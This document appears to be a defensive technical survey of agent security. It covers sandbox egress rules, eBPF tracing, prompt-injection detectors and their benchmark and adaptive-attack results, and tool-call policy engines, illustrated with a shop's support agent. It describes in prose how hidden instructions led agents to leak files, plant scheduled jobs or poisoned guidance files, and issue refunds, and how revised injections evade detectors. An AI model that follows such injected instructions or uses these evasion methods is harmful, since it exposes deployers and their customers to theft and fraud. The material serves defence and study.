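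Anthropic now describes a permitted address as a "capability grant", because it gives access to every function available there. A second proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's own session token. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where the agent's requests look like any other customer's. Anthropic also notes that the standard virtual machine and system-call filters held up, while the proxy it had built itself failed.

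An egress rule can check more than the address, and each added check closes one route:

| What the rule checks | Leak it blocks | Leak it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Upload to an unlisted server | Upload to an attacker's account at a listed service |
| Address and path | Upload through a function the agent never needs | Upload through a function it does need |
| Address, path and account | Upload to someone else's account | A message to the attacker from the deployer's own account |

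For encrypted traffic, the checks in the second and third rows need a proxy that can decrypt it. Even with that proxy, a hidden instruction could make the support agent email one customer's order history to another. The message would go through the shop's mail server from the shop's account, so the address, function and account would all be correct. To block it, the shop needs a rule on the tool call that specifies who may receive which data.

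### NVIDIA's nine sandbox controls

Deployers who want a checklist can start with NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote it for coding agents. It lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones.

| Control | Rating | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Stops data theft and remote control |
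| Block writes outside the working folder | Mandatory | Protects files that the computer later runs automatically |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Protects start-up commands and standing instructions |
| Block reads outside the working folder | Recommended | Hides credentials and other projects |
| Sandbox the whole development environment, including extensions | Recommended | Covers helper programs that start outside the agent |
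| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits kernel exploits |
| Ask the user about every exception, every time | Recommended | Stops one approval from covering later actions |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Leaves the agent with nothing to leak |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from accumulating |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these controls because a check on tool calls can't track what happens after a tool starts another program, so an attacker can use a permitted tool to launch a forbidden one. NVIDIA also advises limiting domain-name lookups to trusted servers, since an agent can hide outgoing data in the lookups. The ranking fits Red Hat's test fairly well. Egress control is mandatory because injected instructions can make an agent send data out without any exploit, while a separate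 kernel matters only if the attacker also has a kernel flaw to use.

The guidance explicitly leaves users to deal with inaccurate model output, and none of the nine controls limits repeated calls or spending. The list therefore covers neither the shop's invented returns policy nor its endless retries.

### How AgentSight connects prompts to system calls

A denied connection in a proxy log does not tell an operator which prompt led to it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tracing tool that tries to recover the link without changing the agent's code. It works in four steps:

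1. **Reading the model traffic.** Agents encrypt their exchanges with a remote model. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data. It copies outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption, then reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.
2. **Tracing system calls.** Other eBPF programs record when the agent starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. A filter in the kernel follows the agent's child processes and discards events from the rest of the machine.
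3. **Joining the two records.** AgentSight uses three clues: whether a process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether file names, web addresses or commands in the response reappear in the system call.
4. **Judging the result.** A second language model receives the combined record and instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

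In the main security case, a coding agent had the task of downloading and building a program. The program's documentation pointed to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, reading a system file of user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model reported an attack with high confidence because the actions did not fit the assigned task.

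In another case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and got the same error each time. AgentSight's monitors detected the unusual resource use, and the second model traced it to the repeated tool error. A counter of identical failed calls might have caught this loop with less computation, but the model's explanation could save an engineer some time.

These cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The second model is also exposed to prompt injection. It runs asynchronously to avoid slowing the agent, and in the security case the record it evaluated already included the theft, so AgentSight raises an alarm in such a case but does not prevent the loss.

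The support agent would suit the first step, since its harness presumably encrypts its calls to the model and the payment provider. If those calls pass through a library that AgentSight can read, the log would contain the customer's hidden instruction and the refund request that followed. It would also contain every customer's email in plain text, so the shop would have to protect the log as carefully as the mailbox.

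An eBPF program on the host cannot trace system calls inside a microVM, so the operator has to run the tracer in the guest. Anthropic's corporate customers had the same problem with Claude Cowork, because their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

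### Following delayed effects with AgentLoupe

AgentSight's clues fail when an effect comes much later or from an unrelated process. For example, a manipulated agent might add a job to the system's scheduler and then exit. When the scheduler runs the job an hour later, the new process does not descend from the agent and starts far outside the half-second window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling the things an agent touches. When the tool captures a new prompt, it labels the thread that sent it with a number, which child processes inherit. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network sockets pass labels on in a similar way. The scheduled job therefore carries the label of the exchange that created it, even after the agent has exited.

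Labels can spread until nearly everything on the machine has one. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number and records a link to the old number instead of merging the two histories. Its labels identify a model exchange, and it only records what happened, whereas Tether's labels mark sensitive data and lead to refusals.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, a scheduled job opened a remote-control connection. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file of standing guidance, and a later, separate session read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to the original exchange. Based on AgentSight's design, Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both, but they leave a side-by-side comparison on such attacks to future work.

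They did compare running times, with five runs per task against three in the original AgentSight test. The figures are the extra time relative to running without a tracer:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe without label passing | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
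| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Both sets of AgentSight results average a 2.9% slowdown, although individual tasks vary widely. The negative value can only be noise, because tracing does not make a computer faster. Differences of a percentage point or two therefore mean little. The slowdown from passing labels is clearer, at least for compilation. All these figures measure the agent's running time and exclude the fees for the second model.

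Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections. An investigator therefore cannot yet treat a label as proof that a prompt caused an action. The labels also exist only in one machine's kernel. If a hidden instruction led the support agent to save a false note in the shop's order database on another server, a later session that read the note would not receive the label.

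### What "eBPF detects prompt injection" can mean

Palo Alto Networks' *Beginner's Guide to AI Security with eBPF* (2025) says that an eBPF program can observe an agent as it processes a prompt, "detecting prompt injection attacks". Errico writes in the AARM specification that eBPF captures raw system calls but not the meaning of an action. The two claims are compatible if eBPF programs can attach at different points.

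An eBPF program attached to a network system call receives encrypted bytes, so it cannot detect a hidden instruction in them. Attached to the encryption library, as in AgentSight, it receives readable text. In both AgentSight and AgentLoupe, a language model outside the kernel decides whether that text contains an attack. The kernel could hardly do this itself, since Bao and colleagues note that an eBPF program has a working stack of only 512 bytes. Their kernel code therefore uses keywords to recognise which messages are prompts and leaves the analysis to other software. The Palo Alto Networks guide does not explain how the company's product evaluates prompts.

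Kernel tracing collects the data, and detection comes from analyzing its content. Tracing in the kernel covers agents whose developers added no logging and records programs that a tool starts indirectly, but it doesn't make the analysis more accurate. A buyer should ask the vendor for the error rates of the model or classifier that analyzes the text, and whether its result is available before or after the agent acts.

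Kernel tracing also depends on a trustworthy kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF system that tracks an agent's processes and files, states this assumption explicitly.

### Turning written instructions into kernel rules with ActPlane

A monitor can enforce specific rules about what the agent does instead of judging text. Many software projects already write such rules in files that coding agents read at the start of a task. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these files in 64 popular code repositories and found 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were instructions for the agent to do or avoid something. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100.

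| What checking the instruction requires | Share of instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language or reasoning | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Reading file contents | 38% | Prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| One system event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events in order, or the path data took | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

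The researchers describe the last three groups, which make up 83% of the instructions, as observable by the system. ActPlane can enforce only the last two, which contain 607 instructions, or 45%. Instructions that depend on earlier events are the rarest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

Most instructions also lack the details a kernel rule needs. For example, "Run the tests" does not specify a command. Among the observable instructions, 64% require knowledge of the project and another 9%, such as a ban on updates without approval, depend on the current task, so a vendor cannot write rules for these in advance.

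ActPlane therefore has a model read an instruction and the repository, then write the rule in a small formal language. A compiler turns the rule into settings for an eBPF engine in the kernel. The engine labels processes, files and network endpoints, and passes the labels on as data moves. For the testing rule, it tracks whether the test command has succeeded since the source code last changed. If not, it kills the commit and sends the agent a message to run the tests first. Other rules block an action before it happens or only send the agent a reminder.

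An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones. ActPlane handles this with a hierarchy in which rules loaded before the agent starts stay in force, and the agent can add restrictions but not remove any. ActPlane claims security only for those preloaded rules. The rules the agent adds help when it is cooperative but makes mistakes.

The main experiment used 38 rules and 190 recorded runs, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. Some runs broke a rule directly through a tool call, while in others the forbidden action was inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. A language model judged whether each run ended correctly.

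| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations to the agent | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would score 40% on this test, so the three checks on tool calls achieved little overall. They performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the hidden ones, which supports NVIDIA's case for enforcement below the tool call. Explanations mattered as much as detection. ActPlane detected nearly as many violations when it gave no explanation, but only 31% of those detections led the agent to comply, compared with 98% when it gave one. An ordinary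 sandbox returns only an error, without an explanation, so it may block an action without getting the agent to comply.

ActPlane also disturbed almost a quarter of the compliant runs, mostly because the model had written a rule too broadly. These runs came close to a violation by design, so ordinary work should trigger fewer errors. The slowdown was small, at 1.9% for a replay of an agent's recorded actions and at most 8.4% for compiling the Linux kernel, though no rule fired during those measurements.

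A second experiment used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without protection, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%) and intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. If those rates held for the earlier example of 100 attacks per million emails, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. The true figure would differ because the 361 tasks are not a sample of ordinary work. Still, a deployer would want a far lower false positive rate before letting ActPlane block customer requests.

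The 74% is also weak evidence about indirect prompt injection. Each task in this collection requests something that requires an unsafe action, and the model read that request before writing the rules. In the shop's case, the request is to answer a customer, and the danger is hidden in an email that nobody has opened yet.

Zheng and colleagues explain that in some of the 28 misses the harm was a chat message, in some it was the content of a file, and in others it happened inside a separate service that the kernel rules did not cover. The first and last kinds closely match the support agent's failures. Its invented returns policy is a message, and its improper refund takes effect at the payment provider.

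### ClawLess and the worst case

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks, which is more pessimistic than ActPlane's assumption. People write the policy as logical formulas, and an automated solver checks it for contradictions, such as giving a downloaded script more rights than the agent that runs it. A compiler then translates the policy into rules on system calls. The agent runs on gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel, and eBPF programs check the calls against the policy.

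One rule forbids the agent from sending anything over the network after it has read a sensitive file, much like Schneider's example. Another lets an agent refer to a password without reading it. The solver can show that a policy is consistent, but not that gVisor or the eBPF programs enforce it correctly. Lu and colleagues assume that those components have no flaws. They report no measurements of attacks stopped, legitimate work blocked or time lost. Their model excludes attacks that only exhaust resources, so it does not cover endless retries.

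The rule about sensitive files would also be awkward in practice. An agent with a remote model has to send the model its history at every turn, so a complete ban on outgoing data would end the task as soon as the agent read a sensitive file. The deployer could exempt the model provider's address, but files leaked from Claude Cowork through that kind of exemption. The deployer would need to check the account as well as the address, or run the model inside the protected network.

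## Experiments with prompt injection detectors

Sandbox rules apply to addresses, files and programs, while a prompt injection detector examines text. A detector could therefore have caught the hidden refund instruction in the customer's email before the support agent acted on it. But the same detector can catch nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another. The result depends mainly on how closely the test resembles the detector's training data and whether the attacker is allowed to revise a failed attack.

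### How detectors work and where they sit

The simplest detectors use pattern matching to find phrases common in attacks. They are fast, but a reworded attack gets past them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source detector. With pattern matching alone, it caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler ones hidden in other content.

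A trained text classifier is usually a small language model that developers fine-tune on labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. It gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseSafe-Guard, a classifier from the search company Perplexity and two universities. It splits a web page into short overlapping pieces, scores each one and keeps the highest score, so harmless text on the rest of a long page cannot lower the score of a short injection.

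Operators can also use a second, general-purpose model as a judge, which reads the text and a written policy and returns a verdict with an explanation. This needs no training data but costs more. Chen and colleagues paid between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages for the strongest commercial models, compared with about $0.18 for BrowseSafe-Guard.

Other detectors check whether a proposed action follows from the user's request. MELON, which Munirathinam lists among published defences, runs the agent's model twice and compares the resulting tool calls. If one run leaves out the user's request, a call that appears in both runs probably came from the content the agent read. The drift score in AARM, the specification for checking agent actions, has a similar purpose.

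This kind of check suits an assistant that gets its requests directly from the user and may encounter attacks in web pages. It suits the support agent less well because a customer's email is both the request and the place where an attacker would hide an instruction, so the harness has no trusted request to compare the refund with.

A detector delays an agent only if the agent has to wait for it. *CourtGuard* (2025) notes that input classifiers can sometimes run at the same time as the main model. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs in parallel with a web agent. It reads the page's text, a screenshot and the user's task, then writes a short analysis and a verdict. It added no delay because it took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per step, while the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds. The harness must still hold each action until the verdict arrives.

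| Detector | Usual position | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Before the model, on inputs and tool results | Very small |
| Small classifier (BrowseSafe-Guard) | Before the model, on inputs and tool results | 0.08–0.21 seconds per page |
| Small model that writes an analysis (WARD) | Alongside the agent, on each page | 2.2–2.5 seconds, in parallel |
| Large model as judge | Before the model or before an action | One more call to a large model |
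| Comparison of tool calls | Before an action | A second run of the agent's model |

The delay from even the slowest of these would hardly matter to the shop, whose customers expect to wait for an email, but a browser agent that reads dozens of pages for one task has much less time to spare.

### High scores on familiar data

The classifier PromptSentinel-X has one of the best published scores. Munirathinam reports that it reached 98.49% accuracy on 465 records and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. That means about seven errors, of which at most two were false alarms. A detector with twice the false positive rate could easily produce the same result on so few records. The test is also far too small to confirm the false positive rate of about 0.01% required in the earlier example of rare attacks.

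Munirathinam also points out that the training and test records came from the same collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates scores. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts. The attacks included injections, requests for harmful content and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules. The classifiers were probes, which read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. A deployer can therefore use one only with access to those activations, which hosted services rarely provide.

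Fomin trained the probes in two ways. The usual way mixes all the datasets and sets aside some texts from each for testing. The stricter way trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, meaning the probe put 8.8% of such pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points, so deployers cannot correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount.

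The cause is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier can score well by learning which dataset a text came from, and a separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. One harmless dataset, for example, is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A detector that learnt from it that emails are usually harmless would be a poor choice for a shop that is attacked by email. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the training texts, and none closed the gap.

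Munirathinam found an even larger drop in the performance of one of prompt-shield's detectors, which looks for sudden changes in writing style. The detector made no errors on the artificial documents released with it. On 50 business documents that Munirathinam had not used in its design, it caught none of the 30 attacks. Several prompt-shield detectors together still caught 22 of them, so combining different methods can help on unfamiliar text.

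Ready-made products have similar trouble. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three openly available guardrail models on 13 public datasets. Averaged across datasets, the models were right 58–69% of the time, missed 46–59% of the texts they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6–10% of harmless ones. The datasets mix injections with jailbreaks and harmful requests, so these figures do not cover injection alone.

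Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft add that operators often cannot check a detector after installing it, because privacy rules forbid staff from reading customers' texts. They trained separate models to predict when a guardrail is wrong. These predictions helped separate reliable decisions from doubtful ones, but an operator had to set aside about half or more of all decisions to bring the error rate among the accepted ones down to 15%. A shop that is allowed to read its own support emails can more simply label a few hundred of them and test the detector on those.

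### Detection on real web pages

Fomin's results suggest testing detectors on pairs of texts that differ only in the attack. Chen and colleagues did this with 38,675 pairs of web pages. Most of the injections came from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection unchanged, replaced private details around it, and made a clean copy of each page, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout.

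Chen and colleagues presented each page in several forms, because some agents read the page's HTML, some read a plain-text version in Markdown, and some read the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. The table gives results for seven of the 17 text detectors. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates that the researchers report.

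| Detector | Attacks caught, HTML | Clean pages flagged, HTML | Clean pages flagged, Markdown | Clean pages flagged, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
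| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

Most of the large models caught nearly every attack but flagged far too many clean pages for automatic blocking. Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did best, though it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. A small specialised detector can therefore beat a large general model on the kind of traffic it was trained for, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do on other traffic.

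The way Chen and colleagues chose the pages may also make every detector look better than it is. They included a page only if a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged it and three large models then mostly agreed that it contained an injection, so the collection lacks injections that all of these missed. However, the clean pages are copies of attacked ones, and ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms.

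The form of the page affected which attacks a detector caught. In Markdown, models caught 14 to 16 percentage points fewer of some kinds of attack, such as those that give the agent a new role, but only 4 points fewer of those that openly tell it to ignore its instructions. One small model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74% of attacks in its best single form and 88% when a flag in any of the three forms counted as a detection, though that rule also combines the false alarms from all three.

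General models were worse at detecting attacks in screenshots than in text. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78 on its best text form and 38 on screenshots. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 100. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots reached 93 and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages.

The collection covers dozens of languages, but about 89% of the attacked pages contain an English injection. In almost a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues give no detection rates by language. The test set has only 27 injections in Polish, for example, so a shop with Polish customers would have to run its own test.

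A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and compared their behaviour with their verdicts in the detection test. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. Even partial movement towards the hidden instruction counted as following it, so these figures are not rates of successful attacks. The result supports a separate detection step, because an agent working on a task does not reliably resist injections it can recognise.

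### When the attacker can revise

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to Fomin, the attacks got past all 12. Munirathinam reports success rates above 90%, but only for the defences as a group. Earlier, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences against indirect injection and, according to Munirathinam, defeated each more than half the time.

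Munirathinam repeated the exercise on a prompt-shield detector that compares new texts with known attacks. It caught 19 of 20 original attacks, but none after an attacker who knew its scoring method rewrote them. In another trial, the full set of prompt-shield detectors caught all 20 texts that had evaded one of them. The attacker had targeted only that detector, so the trial does not show how well the full set would detect attacks designed to evade all of them.

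Chen and colleagues recently tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks, with no separate detector. An automated attacker first tried the original injection from the web. If that failed, it received an analysis of the agent's behaviour, revised the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all.

| Model running the agent | Success of the original injection | Success after revision | Success after revision, where the goal required changing something |
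|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded far more often after revision, so the low success rates in the first column, where it looks about as safe as GPT-5.5, understate the risk. The last column is the closest to the shop's refund, since it covers attacks that must change a file, a message or an account instead of only distorting the agent's answer. The best and worst models differ more than tenfold in that column, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

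These figures come from Perplexity and its university partners, not from the companies that make the models. The adaptive test left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model in the table. It also favoured the attacker by letting it see a record of the agent's steps and restart the agent from the same point, whereas someone who emails the shop gets at most a reply. A real attacker could, however, practise on a similar agent first. The automated attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks, although it needed a separate search for each model.

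### A detector trained against attackers

Cao and colleagues tried to prepare the detector WARD for attackers who revise their injections. They first trained it on about 177,000 examples of attacked and harmless pages. They then added attacks addressed to the detector itself and meant to influence its verdict. In the last stage, an automated attacker wrote injections that got past WARD, the researchers trained WARD on those, and the cycle repeated.

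On a test set of 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless samples, the smaller version of WARD reached 99.3% accuracy. The best of 25 other detectors and general models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 96.4%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, caught 9.4% of the attacks. BrowseSafe, the predecessor of BrowseSafe-Guard, caught 19.4%, partly because some attacks appeared only in the screenshot, which it does not read. WARD had an advantage because Gemini 3 Flash wrote both its training attacks and the test attacks.

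WARD also caught every attack in four outside test sets. Three of these contain no harmless samples, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well on them. The fourth has 2,682 attacks and 2,682 harmless samples, and WARD classified 99.98% of them correctly.

One version of WebAgentGuard, WARD's closest competitor, caught 85% of the attacks in the main test set, but only 23% when the page's code also contained text aimed at the detector. WARD without its second training stage had the same weakness, and on one test set its detection rate fell from 100% to 35%. With that stage, it caught every attack in all 15 combinations of test set and placement. WARD had not seen the wording of these attacks before, but it had seen attacks with the same purpose. Anyone who uses a second model as a judge should also test it against text aimed at the judge.

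Cao and colleagues then let an attacker revise each injection up to 10 times. The attacker got past the smaller WARD on 5.6% of the samples, compared with 28.8% before the last training stage. The same attacker had helped to train WARD, which makes the test easier than it looks. They therefore ran a second test with a different attacker, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising reports. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and about 92% against two older defences. However, they report no false positive rate for those tasks. A web-page detector might flag much of the text simply because it is unfamiliar, which would also keep attacks out.

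WARD has a low false positive rate in its intended use. It flagged about 0.25% of the steps as agents carried out 802 harmless web tasks, and it spoiled at most 0.4% of the tasks. WebAgentGuard's larger version flagged 12–14% of steps. If WARD's rate held for the earlier example of 100 attacks per million emails, about 4% of its alarms would be real. That is better than most detectors could achieve, but it still means 25 false alarms for each attack.

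One of WARD's failures would be hard for any detector to avoid. The attacker placed false but relevant information on a page and made it look like part of the site. The text gave the agent no instructions, so there were no suspicious ones to detect. Cao and colleagues expect that a stricter detector would also flag many helpful features on ordinary websites.

### Whether detectors raise an attacker's cost

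Defenders of detectors can still argue that even a beatable detector is useful if it makes attacks require more effort and alerts someone while they are under way. To test whether a detector makes attacks require more effort, Chen and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard in front of it. The detector replaced any page it flagged with a notice.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
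|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts needed, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector increased the number of attempts an attack took, but by less than its detection rate would suggest. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Had it blocked the same share of pages with revised ones, only about one attempt in 18 would have reached the agent, so 64 attempts would have been equivalent to three or four without the detector. Yet the attacker succeeded more often with 64 attempts against the guarded agent than with eight against the unguarded one, evidently because it learnt to write injections that the detector misses. An increase from 10 attempts to 17 will hardly deter an attacker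 who has automated them.

The detector helps most against attackers who get only one try. It cut the success of unrevised injections by about two thirds, and these are the attacks that browser agents met on real websites. Suspending accounts after an alarm limits more attackers to one try, but it doesn't stop them from practising on a similar agent first.

Alerts are useful only if staff can deal with them. In this test BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6.9% of clean pages, which would mean about 69,000 false alarms on a million emails. Chen and colleagues also report a stricter threshold, at which the detector flags 0.9% of clean Markdown pages and catches about 84% of the attacks (calculated from its F1 score). That would still produce nearly 9,000 false alarms on a million emails.

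With BrowseSafe-Guard blocking pages automatically, the agent failed about one more harmless task in 15. Against unrevised injections, the detector prevented fewer than three successful attacks per 100 attacked pages. If 100 pages in every million contained an attack, the agent would fail roughly 25,000 more harmless tasks for each attack prevented. The stricter threshold would improve that ratio, but blocking every flagged page makes sense only where attacks are common or a single successful attack would do great harm.

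The shop could instead run the detector on every email but send a flagged email to staff only if the agent then requests a refund. If one email in 20 leads to a refund request, a false positive rate of 1% would cause about 500 reviews per million emails instead of 10,000. A false alarm would delay a refund, but the customer would still get a reply. The shop would still have no protection against injections that the detector misses or that change only the agent's reply.

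## Experiments with rules that decide each tool call

A detector looks for attacks in text, so an attacker can reword the text until the detector misses the attack. A policy engine checks the requested action instead. A customer can ask for a $5,000 refund in any words, but the agent's tool call must still contain the number 5,000.

In the designs that researchers have tested since 2025, the model only proposes tool calls. The harness passes each proposal to the policy engine before running it. The engine can check the tool's name and arguments, the user the agent is working for, and where the data in the arguments came from. If the engine refuses a call, it usually returns an error so that the model can try something else. The designs differ in which of these facts they use and in who writes the rules.

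### Written rules on single calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Any transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the model reconsider its plan, although this last response leaves the decision with the model.

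The researchers tested AgentSpec on agents that write programs, control a household robot or drive a car. They did not test prompt injection, since the danger came from the user's own instructions or from traffic situations. Without the rules, the robot agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with them it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the programming agent tried to run in response to risky instructions, but the researchers inspected those 333 and found 58 harmless. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

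Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test collections' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that short rules can express known dangers, but not that a deployer would think of the right rules beforehand. This matters because AgentSpec permits any action that no rule covers.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses that default by refusing any call that no rule allows. It is designed for assistants that handle many kinds of request, so a model reads each request and writes rules for that task alone. Summarising an inbox, for example, requires a tool that reads email but not one that sends it.

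An agent sometimes learns which permissions a task needs only after starting it. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. The list includes sending a summary on Slack, so the rules now have to allow Slack messages. But another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following it would also require a new permission. Progent lets a model propose new rules after each tool result, then compares them with the old ones using an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked. Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule, so a manipulated model can't grant itself a new permission.

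*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that the updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The second objection applies fully if the deployer automatically approves every expansion. Automatically refusing every expansion removes that dependence, but then the agent could not post Alice's summary.

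Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. The support agent's requests come from customers' emails, so an attacker could influence any rules a model wrote from them. The shop therefore needs its own fixed rules, which Progent supports and generated rules cannot override.

### A refund policy and an injected email

Suppose the shop writes the following policy, here in simplified notation:

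```
allow look_up_order  when order.customer = ticket.customer
allow issue_refund   when order.customer = ticket.customer
                     and amount <= $100
                     and destination = order.original_payment_method
allow send_reply     when recipient = ticket.customer
allow read_email     when email belongs to the current ticket
refuse everything else
```

The engine takes the order's customer and payment method from the shop's database, and the ticket's customer from the login session, never from the email or the model.

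A customer now writes about a late parcel and hides a list of instructions below the signature. In the worst case, the agent tries to follow all of them.

| Call the agent proposes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $400 on last year's order | Refused | Over $100 |
| Refund $90 to a different card | Refused | Not the original payment method |
| Email the order history to an outside address | Refused | Not the customer on the ticket |
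| Look up another customer's order | Refused | Wrong customer |
| Refund $90 on last year's order to the original card | Allowed | Every condition holds |
| Refund $100 on that order four times | Allowed | Each call is within the limit |
| Tell the customer that returns are open for 90 days | Allowed | Correct recipient |

Even if the email fools the agent completely, the $400 refund still fails as a single payment.

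The undeserved $90 refund passes because the attacker is the customer who owns the card. To distinguish it from a refund the shop owes, the engine needs another fact, such as a warehouse record that the goods came back. The shop could require that record for returns, but a refund for a damaged item often depends on the customer's account. For those cases, the shop can send the request to staff or accept some losses of up to $100.

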